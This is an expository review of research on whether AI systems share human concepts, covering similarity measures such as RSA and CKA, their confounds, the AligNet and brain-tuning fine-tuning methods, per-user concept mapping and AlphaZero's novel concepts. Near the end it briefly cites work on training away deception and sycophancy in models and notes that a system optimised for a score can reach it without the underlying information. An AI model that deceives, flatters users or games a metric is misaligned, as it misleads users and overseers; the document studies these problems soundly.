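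Researchers can address this problem by testing on controlled stimuli, which separate features that usually go together, as the frog and the teddy bear do. If they don't know which features to separate, they can look for "controversial stimuli", on which two models make opposite predictions. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because the same confound can be present throughout the dataset. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes unknown confounds from such complex images.

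They also acknowledge that their simulations don't show that confounds produced any published result. The confound in their own networks was easy to detect, because the score fell when they tested on photographs without the pixel.

Another reply is that a representation consists of its similarities to other representations, so two systems with the same geometry represent the items in the same way, whatever features they use. This is partly right, since a blind person and a sighted person recognise dogs by different cues, and we wouldn't normally say that they have different concepts of a dog. But the two people also agree about unusual dogs, while the pixel network fails on any dog without the pixel it relies on. So the features matter if they lead the systems to treat new cases differently.

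The choice of items can affect a result even without a deliberate confound. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied this with vowels, where acoustics provides an independent answer to check against. Two resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a map, and the researchers measured how well various systems reproduced that map in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models beat simple measurements of the sound spectrum by 0.0545. Changing which vowels were tested, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average, whereas going from five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005. The ranking of the models stayed stable under such choices, but the ranking of the languages didn't.

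### Measures that disagree

According to *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), there are over 100 methods for comparing representations. To find out which ones work, researchers need cases where they already know which systems are alike.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues built six tests of this kind in *ReSi* (2024) and used them to evaluate 24 measures. In one test, networks trained on correct labels should score as more similar to each other than to networks trained on random labels. In another, two networks should score as less similar the more their answers differ. The tests covered networks for images, text and graphs (data about connections, such as which papers cite each other).

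No measure did best in every domain. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between items, ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. RSA didn't stand out overall.

In one of the six tests, which is about confounds, Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to the training data that gave away the right answer more reliably for some groups of networks than for others. They then compared the networks on data where the clue was random. In their detailed examples, RSA separated the groups of image networks perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For BERT, a language model, RSA scored 0.47, and none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. Controlled items may therefore fail to reveal a difference between language models, at least with these measures.

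Wu and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on RSA. They asked how well four measures distinguish families of vision models, using 35 models that differed in design and training. They scored each measure by

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread

RSA scored highest (3.95), followed by soft matching (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). This doesn't contradict the other benchmark, which uses a different criterion. A measure gets a high d′ by picking up differences in design or training, but two models of different designs could still share a concept. Wu and colleagues note that models from different families sometimes converge.

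*From Layers to Networks* (2026), which evaluates a newer measure on the same six tests, also calls the performance of such measures "very task-dependent". *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that the problem is deeper, because different measures match up different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and nothing settles which of these mechanisms matter for recognising objects.

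A measure can also give a nearly perfect score to a system that lacks important information. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend either to the colour of moving dots or to their motion. Even when the CKA similarity score was close to its maximum, a classifier identified the monkey's task less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings.

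In the four-item example, person A's first voxel separates animals from vehicles, and its squared responses add up to 36. The second voxel separates the dog from the cat, and its squared responses add up to only 4. CKA squares these totals, which gives 1,296 and 16. The second voxel has 10% of the variance but only about 1% of the weight in CKA.

If a model loses the second voxel, the dog and the cat become the same point, but its CKA score with Person A is still 0.99. Angular Procrustes, a score based on the angle that remains after the best rotation, falls to 0.80. In one of the monkey datasets, Cloos and colleagues found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

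They also found no threshold for a good score that applies to every set of recordings. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 may be good for one set, while a good score for another must be above 0.8.

One could object that these numbers served only to score well. A network trained to recognise objects needs the information for its task, so it may be less likely to score highly without that information. The objection is weaker for a system trained to raise its alignment score.

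### Representing a distinction and using it

Suppose a language model's activations differ between stories in which a patient agreed to an operation and stories in which the patient refused. A classifier could learn to tell, from the activations alone, whether the patient agreed. But if the model gives the surgeon the same advice in both cases, it represents the distinction without using it. The same problem affects brain data, because researchers may decode a signal that plays no part in what the brain does next.

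Researchers can test for use by changing the activations while the model runs. They first look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to the distinction, for example by subtracting the average activation for "refused" stories from the average for "agreed" stories. If h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove the distinction or strengthen it:

removed: h − (h · v)v

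strengthened: h + αv, where α sets the strength

They then compare the model's output with and without the change. As a control, they make a change of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

For example, suppose h is (3, 1) and the second number carries the distinction, so v is (0, 1). Removing the distinction gives (3, 0). If the next stage of the model uses only the first number, its output is 3 before and after, so the distinction had no effect. If the next stage adds twice the second number to the first, its output falls from 5 to 3. A classifier could detect the distinction in h equally well in both cases.

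SharedSAE strengthened a shared feature in four language models, which pushed each model towards the same concept. This shows that the feature can influence what the models write, but not that they rely on it in ordinary use. Removing the feature tests that more directly, though the result can still mislead because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Similarity scores can miss differences in how networks work. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and trained others with an added pressure that made individual units specialise in one digit. Both kinds were right about 98.5% of the time. The RSA score between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, about the same as the score of 0.958 between ordinary networks.

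But the specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits, and they did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28.2% correct, compared with 31.8%). The gap and the networks are small, but a match on clear images didn't guarantee the same behaviour on blurred ones. The researchers changed the training, not the activations of a finished network, so this doesn't directly test which information the networks used.

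A feature's contribution to the geometry also may not reflect how much the system uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of their input. The RSA scores between networks also depended heavily on how difficult the features were, whereas ideally the highest scores would go to pairs that do the same two tasks.

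A low score can be misleading too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example that we can picture as four neurons encoding compass directions. Each neuron responds most to one direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, the response patterns for those four directions are all 1.41 apart. If every neuron's preference turns by 45 degrees, the pattern for north is 1 from those for east and west but still 1.41 from the one for south. The geometry has changed, but a later stage can recover every direction perfectly from either set of neurons. The two codes are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike.

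Behavioural data avoid part of the problem, because a system that rates "agreed" and "refused" as different has used the distinction at least to give the rating. It may still ignore the distinction when it advises the surgeon, so the best evidence is a test on the task where the concept matters, with an intervention to check what produced the behaviour.

### From tables to justice

Most tests so far have used things people can see, such as animals, tools and colours. Instructions to AI systems also depend on words like "harm" and "consent", and a good match on visible things may not extend to these words.

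*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the match between people and language models comes from concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something we can sense. Forty German speakers made odd-one-out choices for all 9,880 trios of 40 nouns. The researchers turned the choices into a dissimilarity matrix and compared it with the word vectors of five older language models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec.

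They then used a linear model to predict each word's vector from its concreteness rating, and subtracted the prediction. The match with people fell by 20.6% on average. For word2vec it fell by 26%, which would leave a correlation of about 0.39. Removing word length, word frequency or similarity of spelling lowered the match by at most 7.6%.

Concreteness mattered more than anything else the researchers tested, but about four-fifths of the match remained without it. The choice of words may also have exaggerated its importance, because they deliberately included very concrete and very abstract nouns. They also took the BERT and GPT-2 vectors from before the models process any context, so the results are weak evidence of how even those models interpret a word in a sentence.

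Matching people on concreteness isn't an error, since the difference between a table and justice is a real part of what the words mean. The trouble is that it can hide disagreement about the abstract words themselves. Suppose a person and a model rate how different six words are: "hammer", "saw", "rope", "harm", "consent" and "fairness". Both give 6 to every pair of a concrete and an abstract word, and they agree on the concrete pairs, with ratings of 1, 2 and 3. They disagree on the abstract pairs:

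| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| consent–fairness | 1 | 3 |
| harm–consent | 2 | 2 |
| harm–fairness | 3 | 1 |

Their ratings have a correlation of 0.94 over all 15 pairs, but −1 over the three abstract pairs. In the colour study, too, the correlation could be high even when almost no individual colours were matched correctly. Researchers studying abstract concepts should therefore report a separate score for them, as the 2008 study did for animate and inanimate things.

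The ownership study is closer to the moral concepts that matter for safety, and its models often missed how people divided into camps. In the study of words from spoken stories, the models' weak points included emotional and social meaning. Both results suggest that a good score for objects may not carry over to a concept such as consent, which depends on what people want and how they treat each other.

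A good test of consent would also need items that separate consent from the word "yes". In many stories, people say yes when they consent and no when they don't, so a system could match people's ratings by tracking that word. The test should include someone who says yes under threat, someone who says yes without knowing what they are agreeing to, and someone who freely agrees with a nod. If the system's ratings still match people's, the word "yes" can't explain the match. Researchers would then have to check whether the system also acts differently in these cases.

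People differ more on abstract words than on concrete ones, so the noise ceiling (the best possible score) is probably lower for abstract words. A score of 0.5 for "harm" could therefore be closer to its ceiling than a score of 0.6 for "hammer" is to its own.

### What a score needs to come with

A claim that an AI system shares a concept with people needs more than a high score. Researchers should also report:

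- how well people match each other on the same items, by the same measure;
- results on items that separate the concept from features that usually go with it;
- a separate score for the distinctions that matter, such as those among abstract words;
- results from more than one measure, including one that responds to small differences;
- evidence that the system acts on the concept in the task where it matters, ideally from an intervention.

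## Can AI systems be trained to have more human-like concepts?

Researchers can bring an AI system's representations closer to people's in two ways. They can leave the system unchanged and fit a map that rearranges its output, or they can train it further so that its own representations change. A map takes little computation to fit and is easy to remove, but it can only use the information in the system's output. If a network represents a dog and a cat identically, no map can distinguish them. Further training, known as fine-tuning, also changes the network's earlier layers, so the network may start to use a difference it previously discarded, but it may also get worse at something else.

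### Fitting a map to people's choices

AligNet, a training method for vision models, uses both approaches. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began by fitting a linear map to the THINGS odd-one-out choices. The map turns an image's representation x into

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The similarity s of two images is the dot product of their new representations. For a trio of images i, j and k, the model's probability of treating i and j as the closest pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

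q(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

The simplest way to fit the map is to look for the W and b that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The network from the four-item example places the dog at (3, 1), the car at (3, −1) and the cat at (−3, 1). The dot product is 8 for dog and car, −8 for dog and cat, and −10 for cat and car, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the car. If W divides the first number by 3 and multiplies the second by 3, the dog moves to (1, 3), the car to (1, −3) and the cat to (−1, 3). The dot product is now 8 for dog and cat and −8 for dog and car, so the network picks the car, as most people would.

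A stretch like this would make a similarity score misleading, but here the aim is to change the grouping. Too much stretching can still spoil distinctions the network already makes well. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two maps from earlier work, global and gLocal. The global map matched people slightly better but did worse on other vision tasks.

They therefore add a penalty, λ‖W − cI‖², where c is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. If W equals cI, the map scales everything by the same factor, and every image keeps its nearest neighbours. The penalty grows as W moves away from cI. In the example, W has 1/3 and 3 on its diagonal, so c is 1.67 and the penalty is 3.56λ.

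A single choice also doesn't show how close the decision was. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model of the THINGS choices, which gives each object an average position and a degree of uncertainty on every dimension. From this they calculated a probability p for each of the three pairs in a trio. They then fitted the map to these probabilities instead of the choices, by minimising

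Σ p log(p / q), summed over the three pairs

Suppose the human probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.04, while a model that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.36. Both models pick the same odd one out, but the second is far too confident.

The researchers fitted this map to SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained to match images with text. The model's agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The map therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the model's original score and the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

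### Changing the model itself

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain why fine-tuning other vision models on the same human choices does not work. The choices cover only a few thousand images, so a powerful model quickly overfits to them and loses many of its earlier skills.

AligNet avoids this by using SigLIP with its fitted map as a teacher in place of people. The researchers sorted about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, into 500 clusters based on the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million trios, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, because random trios would nearly always have contained three different categories. The teacher gave probabilities for every trio. Using more than ten million trios did not further improve results on other tasks.

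The last step was to fine-tune several other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

minimise (average of Σ p log(p / q) over the trios) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The student's weights are θ, and θ₀ is what they were before fine-tuning. The last term keeps θ close to θ₀ so that fine-tuning doesn't erase what the student learned earlier.

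To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On trios from three different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people between 36.1% and 57.4% of the time. The lowest score, barely better than guessing, came from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning raised agreement to between 65.7% and 68.6%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others only 61.9% of the time, so the fine-tuned models predicted the typical answer better than an individual did.

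The improvement was smaller when all three images came from the same category. Agreement ranged from 46.0% to 62.9% before fine-tuning and from 58.9% to 62.9% after, still below the 65.9% for a single person. When two images shared a category and the third didn't, many of the original models already did about as well as people, and fine-tuning brought the others up to that level.

AligNet mostly corrected the broad groupings. In one of the original models, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they were closer to other animals.

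The students also matched people more closely on tasks they weren't trained on, such as rating pairs of objects or arranging many objects by similarity. For the arrangements, the rank correlation with people rose by a factor of up to 14.5. Such a large factor is only possible if the initial correlation was very low. For example, a rise from 0.03 to 0.43 would be enough. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On trios from three different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

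### Training on brain recordings

Brain recordings are another possible training signal. In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text model, using recordings from people reading a chapter of a book. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned three speech models using fMRI data from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories.

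The model receives the sound of a story, and an added output layer predicts the listener's brain activity in tens of thousands of voxels. Training adjusts both the model's inner layers and the added layer to reduce the squared error of these predictions. Moussa and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each listener. They then used ridge regression to measure how well the models' representations predicted brain activity in new data.

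In late language regions, which process meaning, brain-tuning improved the match by about 30% for two of the models, Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. It brought no significant improvement for the third, Whisper, or for any model in primary auditory cortex, which mostly processes sound. When the researchers shuffled blocks of the brain data so that it no longer fitted the story, training made the match worse, so the gain depended on the brain activity corresponding to the story and not just on extra training.

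Moussa and colleagues also looked at why the models matched the brain. They removed simple sound features, such as sequences of speech sounds, from each model's representations and measured the loss:

percentage drop = 100 × (match before − match after) / match before

If the match falls from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, the drop is 75%, which means most of the original match came from sound. In late language regions, brain-tuning made this drop smaller for all three models. Whisper's overall score hardly changed, but less of it now depended on sound.

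The models also got better at practical tasks such as recognising speech and identifying words. The exception was emotion recognition, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. In the later layers, words with related meanings, such as "divine" and "god", also became closer together relative to words that sound alike, such as "divine" and "divide". These improvements fall far short of showing that a model has a more human-like concept of fairness.

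A model tuned to one listener may not suit another. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single speech model on brain recordings from three people, about 16 hours each. The tuned model needed only a fifth as much brain data as the original to match new people equally well. The overall match improved by up to 50%, and the benefit carried over to other listeners and stories.

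All three people shared one output layer, and their brains were matched by anatomy. This worked better than the shared response model or a separate output layer for each person. It also worked better than training on the group's average response, possibly because averaging discards informative signals from individuals.

But a shared output layer still gives the same prediction for everyone who hears the same words. If three people's responses at one moment are 1, 2 and 6, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average, 3. Training on each person in turn may help in other ways, but researchers can only recover the differences between people afterwards, by fitting a separate regression for each person.

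### Human-like groupings from eight labels

A model may not need human judgments or brain data to match people better. Mehta and Bonner got their high scores by training networks to sort photographs into a few broad classes, without similarity judgments.

The labels came from an existing network's representations of ImageNet photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median along the direction in which the representations varied most gives two classes, and splitting along the next two directions as well gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each label therefore carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label with 1,000 options.

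Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the collection, matched people's similarity judgments better than a network trained with 1,000 classes on the whole collection. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. A network trained with these classes matched people's judgments better than the 1,000-class network, though not as well as one whose eight classes came from CLIP.

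The training still relies indirectly on human knowledge, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote and the researchers chose the hand-made classes. The labels also have to be meaningful, since classes based on raw pixels gave a poor match with the brain. Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with ordinary pretrained models, so the results don't show that coarse labels work better than AligNet.

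Both methods probably work for a similar reason. Training on 1,000 categories rewards a network for telling a poodle from a terrier, but not for placing both of them closer to a lizard than to a truck. AligNet and coarse labels both encourage these broad groupings, which have a large effect on similarity scores. However, training a network to separate only eight classes does little to teach it the difference between a poodle and a terrier. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising fine categories requires further learning.

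### Does a closer match make a system better?

In 2023, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Models that matched people's similarity judgments either very closely or very poorly learned better from a few examples than those in between.

Information theory offers an intuition for this. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about which things are alike. If it always agrees or always disagrees with people, you can work out their answer from the model's. If it agrees half the time, its answer gives you no information about theirs. Closely matching people is therefore one way for a model to learn from few examples, but not the only one.

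Existing models differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't show that a closer match to human concepts itself helps. AligNet provides a more direct test by comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave each model one labelled image per category and had it classify new images. Accuracy was higher after fine-tuning in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of pet photographs, one model became 2.7 times as accurate.

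The fine-tuned models were also more robust. They did better when the test images showed different kinds of the same thing from the training images, as when a model learns "dog" from poodles and must then recognise terriers. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Some of this improvement may have come from the teacher's general knowledge of images. The teacher, SigLIP-So400m, is larger than most of the students and was trained on a huge collection of images and text, so a student that copies it could improve even without learning anything about human similarity.

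### Learning what people value

If concepts come before values, a system with human-like representations should also learn human values more easily. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this in a simulation. They gave each of 100 imaginary actions a random morality score between −3 and 3, and defined the similarity of two actions as

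similarity = 6 − |difference between their scores|

In the paper's example, saving a life might score 3, walking a neighbour's dog 1 and stealing a wallet −2. Saving a life would then have a similarity of 4 to walking the dog but only 1 to stealing the wallet.

At each step, a simple learning program chose one of ten available actions and received a noisy version of that action's score as its reward. The program had data on how similar the actions were but not on their scores, so it could use a high reward for one action to predict high rewards for similar ones. The run ended once the program had chosen the best kind of action several times in a row.

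To make the program's representations less human-like, Wynn and colleagues replaced up to 80 of the scores with random ones before calculating the similarities. They ran 4,500 simulations for each of two learning programs. Programs whose similarities were closer to the true ones earned more, learned faster and took fewer immoral actions while learning. Even programs whose similarities had a correlation of about 0.35 with the true ones did better than a standard method that had no similarity information.

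The similarities in this experiment came directly from the morality scores, so the "human-like" representation already contained most of what the program had to learn. People judging general similarity would probably say that stealing a wallet is quite similar to returning one, since both involve a wallet and its owner, but a program that relied on this similarity would draw the wrong moral conclusion. The experiment shows that representing the similarities that matter for a value helps, but not that matching people's general sense of similarity has the same effect.

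Wynn and colleagues say that value alignment requires an AI system's representations to match people's. Their simulations suggest a weaker claim, because programs with badly distorted similarities still learned which actions were best. These programs took longer and did more harm while learning, which matters a great deal if the learning happens in the real world.

### What a closer match can cost

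A system can lose useful information when researchers train it to match people, because people ignore many differences that a machine can use. Suppose a network responds to a faint texture in medical scans that is an early sign of disease. Two scans that differ only in this texture look the same to most people, so training on their similarity judgments would make the network represent the scans more similarly. AligNet's penalties limit such losses but may not prevent them all, and 8 of the 40 one-shot comparisons showed no improvement.

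Training on human judgments can also pass on human mistakes. If most people group a whale with a shark rather than a cow, a model trained on their choices will tend to do the same, even if it previously grouped whales with other mammals. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment contains flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

Fine-tuning could also spread mistakes. AligNet's student models had quite different representations before fine-tuning and much more similar ones afterwards. If the teacher model misrepresents some kind of object, every student may learn the same error, and comparing the students' answers will no longer reveal it.

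Another drawback is that AligNet represents everyone by the same average. Its human probabilities show that some choices are uncertain, but not why. If half of people think a tomato belongs with an apple and half think it belongs with a carrot, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, just as they would be if every individual were undecided. Muttenthaler and colleagues say their method doesn't yet handle differences between individuals and cultures.

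Finally, training may improve the score on a test without having much effect elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make AI systems behave well, often generalises poorly. Efforts by the AI company Anthropic to shape the character of its model Claude often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure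 their progress.

Both results are about behaviour, not concepts, but the same question applies to training on similarity judgments. AligNet's benefits extended to new images and new tasks, but all the tasks involved vision. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have similar gaps, because predicting the next word mostly requires telling likely words apart. Fine-tuning a language model on people's comparisons of stories about consent might improve its comparisons of new stories without changing the advice it gives.

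## Could these methods map an AI system's concepts to one user's?

AligNet moves a model towards the average person, so every user gets the same model. The brain methods suggest that we could instead leave the AI system unchanged and fit a small mapping for each user. Neuroscientists already fit a mapping like this when they scan somebody new.

Their procedure has five steps, and researchers have tried only some of them with AI systems.

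| Step | With brains | With an AI system and one user |
|---|---|---|
| Build a shared space from many people's data | Done | Done for average judgments |
| Collect a small calibration set from the new person | Done | Tried with questionnaires and autobiographies |
| Fit a personal mapping into the shared space | Done | Proposal |
| Test on items left out of the fit | Done | Tried for predictions based on autobiographies |
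| Translate back into the person's own terms | Done | Proposal |

For the user who asked for a poster that was "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", a developer would first build a shared space from many people's ratings of posters. The user would then compare a few dozen posters, and software would fit a mapping to most of those comparisons and check it on the rest. Translating back would mean turning a direction in the AI system's space into a change this user would recognise, such as "less text", much as hyperalignment maps the group's pattern back into one brain.

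### How much brain data a new person needs

In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) trained a program to reconstruct photographs from the brain activity of people looking at them. They used 30 to 40 hours of fMRI data from each of seven people, then added an eighth person with only one hour of data.

Each person has their own linear map from at least 13,000 voxels to a shared space of 4,096 dimensions. The rest of the program, which is the same for everyone, turns a pattern in the shared space into CLIP's representation of the photograph. People can look at entirely different photographs because CLIP's representations link one person's brain activity to another's.

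One test was to match photographs and brain activity, with 300 candidates to choose from. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

| Task | One hour of the new person's data | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the photograph that goes with the brain activity | 57.4% | 98.3% |
| Find the brain activity that goes with the photograph | 79.0% | 98.8% |

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, transferred language decoders between three people. These decoders use brain activity to produce text with roughly the meaning of a story someone is hearing. A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. Decoders trained on the other two people's data scored 9.2 when the researchers aligned the brains using 70 minutes of stories, and 8.3 when they used 70 minutes of silent films.

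Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, mapped which word meanings activate each part of a new person's cortex. They used five hours of stories per person to fit a table of weights that predicts other people's brain activity from word meanings. A second table predicts the new person's activity from the other people's, and as little as 24 minutes of shared stories was enough to fit it. Multiplying the two tables gives a model that predicts the new person's activity directly from word meanings.

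To check the result, they listed the 20 words, out of 10,470, that should activate each voxel most. The lists shared over 10% of their words with lists from a model trained on five hours of the new person's own data, compared with 0.19% expected by chance. Borrowing from other people also worked better than using the same amount of the new person's data alone, even with more than three hours of it, though the advantage shrank as that amount grew.

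Other people's data therefore helps most when the new person has provided little. When researchers can collect as much as they like, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) recommends recording each person for longer rather than adding people. That advice is based on 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, far more than a typical user would give.

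Researchers have also linked individual brains to a language model's own space, as Wang (2025) did with recordings from 159 people in four languages. But working out what someone saw or heard is easier than working out what it means to them. MindEye2 uses the same training target for a photograph of a dog whoever looks at it, so training pushes each person's map to discard whatever is unusual about that person's response to dogs. Keeping those differences requires a target that comes from the person, such as one based on their own similarity judgments.

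### Fifty concepts, 1,225 questions

Ratings are also more practical than brain scans for ordinary users, but they take time. Fifty concepts form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. At five seconds per rating, rating every pair once takes about an hour and 40 minutes, and repeating pairs to check for consistency would take longer. The AI system can rate all the pairs itself, so the main limit is the user's time.

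Other people's ratings can reduce it. Psychologists have long used a method called individual differences scaling, which gives everyone the same map of the items but lets each person stretch it differently:

(distance between items i and j)² = Σ wₖ × (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)², summed over the dimensions k

Here xᵢₖ is item i's position on dimension k, estimated from everyone's data, and wₖ is that dimension's weight for this user. With five dimensions, there are five weights to estimate instead of 1,225 distances. Because ratings are noisy, the user would probably need to give at least a few dozen, not just five.

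If people fall into camps, even fewer questions may be enough. In the earlier tomato example, one camp puts the tomato 2 from an apple and 8 from a carrot, and the other does the reverse. Suppose a person's ratings typically vary by about 2 points from one occasion to the next. If a new user rates tomato and apple as 2 apart, the probability that they belong to the first camp rises from 50% to 99%. The system can then predict, without asking, that they will rate tomato and carrot about 7.9 apart.

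Adaptive sampling means choosing each question, based on the answers so far, to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. The evidence that a rating provides about the user's camp grows with the square of the difference between the camps' ratings. Asking about tomato and apple, where the camps differ by 6 points, therefore provides as much evidence as 36 questions about a pair where they differ by 1. Asking whether a dog is more like a cat or a van would provide very little, because almost everyone would give the same answer.

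A system could mistake an unusual user for a typical member of the nearest camp. A cook, for example, might think of the tomato as similar to both the apple and the carrot. The cook would also answer 2 to the first question, and the system would wrongly predict 7.9 with just as much confidence. The system should therefore ask some questions at random and use the answers to check its predictions.

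### Attempts to match one person

In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system with a personality like the user's would also judge things as the user does. They asked 241 people to place items on a scale, such as "beach" between "calm" and "crowded". They also gave a language model life stories for 200 invented characters and had it do the same task in the role of each character. The people filled in personality questionnaires, as did the model in each role.

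The researchers scored each pairing of a person with a character over six items:

score = 1 − average difference between their placements

The placements run from 0 to 1. People scored 0.667 with the character whose personality was most like theirs, and 0.651 with the characters on average. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is only about 3 points on the 200-point slider. Neither score shows a close match, since two pointers placed at random along the scale would also score 0.667 on average.

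Differences in personality explained little of the variation in scores. A single measure of overall difference accounted for 7%. Separate measures of eight traits and five decision-making styles accounted for 12%, and adding the person's confidence in their answers raised this to 19%. But confident people tended to choose more extreme positions, so the last increase may reflect how they used the slider more than how well a character matched them.

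Li and colleagues chose the characters by personality and didn't use anyone's placements to improve the match. The brain procedure would instead fit a mapping to some of a person's placements and test it on the rest. People were also asked to guess where a like-minded peer would place each item, while the characters were asked to answer for themselves.

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) comes closer to the brain procedure because it uses a person's own words and tests on new material. The study used 14 historical autobiographies. A language model turned the first half of each book into a roughly 5,000-word description of how the author tended to reason. Another model used the description to predict how the author would respond to situations from the second half. Five language models then graded each prediction against what the author had written.

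The descriptions improved the predictions overall, especially for authors the model knew little about. They provided most of the benefit of the full first half with about 4% as much text. Gulaya also tried giving the model another author's description, and attributes the benefit to the correct content rather than the format. But the descriptions could worsen answers to questions that depended on remembering a fact.

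Language models wrote the descriptions, made the predictions and graded them, so they may have shared misunderstandings of an author. A good prediction also doesn't show which concepts produced it. A model could predict that someone will refuse an offer without having that person's concept of fairness.

### Concepts only the AI system has

Transferring maps between brains works partly because people are alike. Tang and Huth note that people have largely the same specialised brain regions, though their exact positions vary. People also have similar bodies and grow up among other people. An AI system doesn't have this anatomy or upbringing, although it may have learned from a great deal of human writing. In the study of eight brains, rotations worked far better between people than between a person and an artificial network.

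The user and the AI system may also each have concepts that the other lacks. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", a slowly growing affection that is more than liking, less than love and never romantic. A full explanation would have to cover a lot of Korean culture. Kim's example from the machine's side is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which players still discuss.

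A shared space built from people has no dimension for a concept that only the AI system has. Suppose the system represents something as (3, 1, 5), and the third number has no human counterpart. The mapping keeps (3, 1), which is Person A's pattern for a dog, so it translates the unfamiliar concept as "dog".

Researchers can study such concepts in chess because experts can show what they have learned by solving new puzzles. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

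They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before it plays. The researchers looked for directions that were more strongly present in the sequence it chose than in those it rejected. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Can another system learn it?** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. They used only concepts for which some earlier version understood chess but rarely chose the same moves as the final one. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
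- **Is it new to people?** They ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through its network, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

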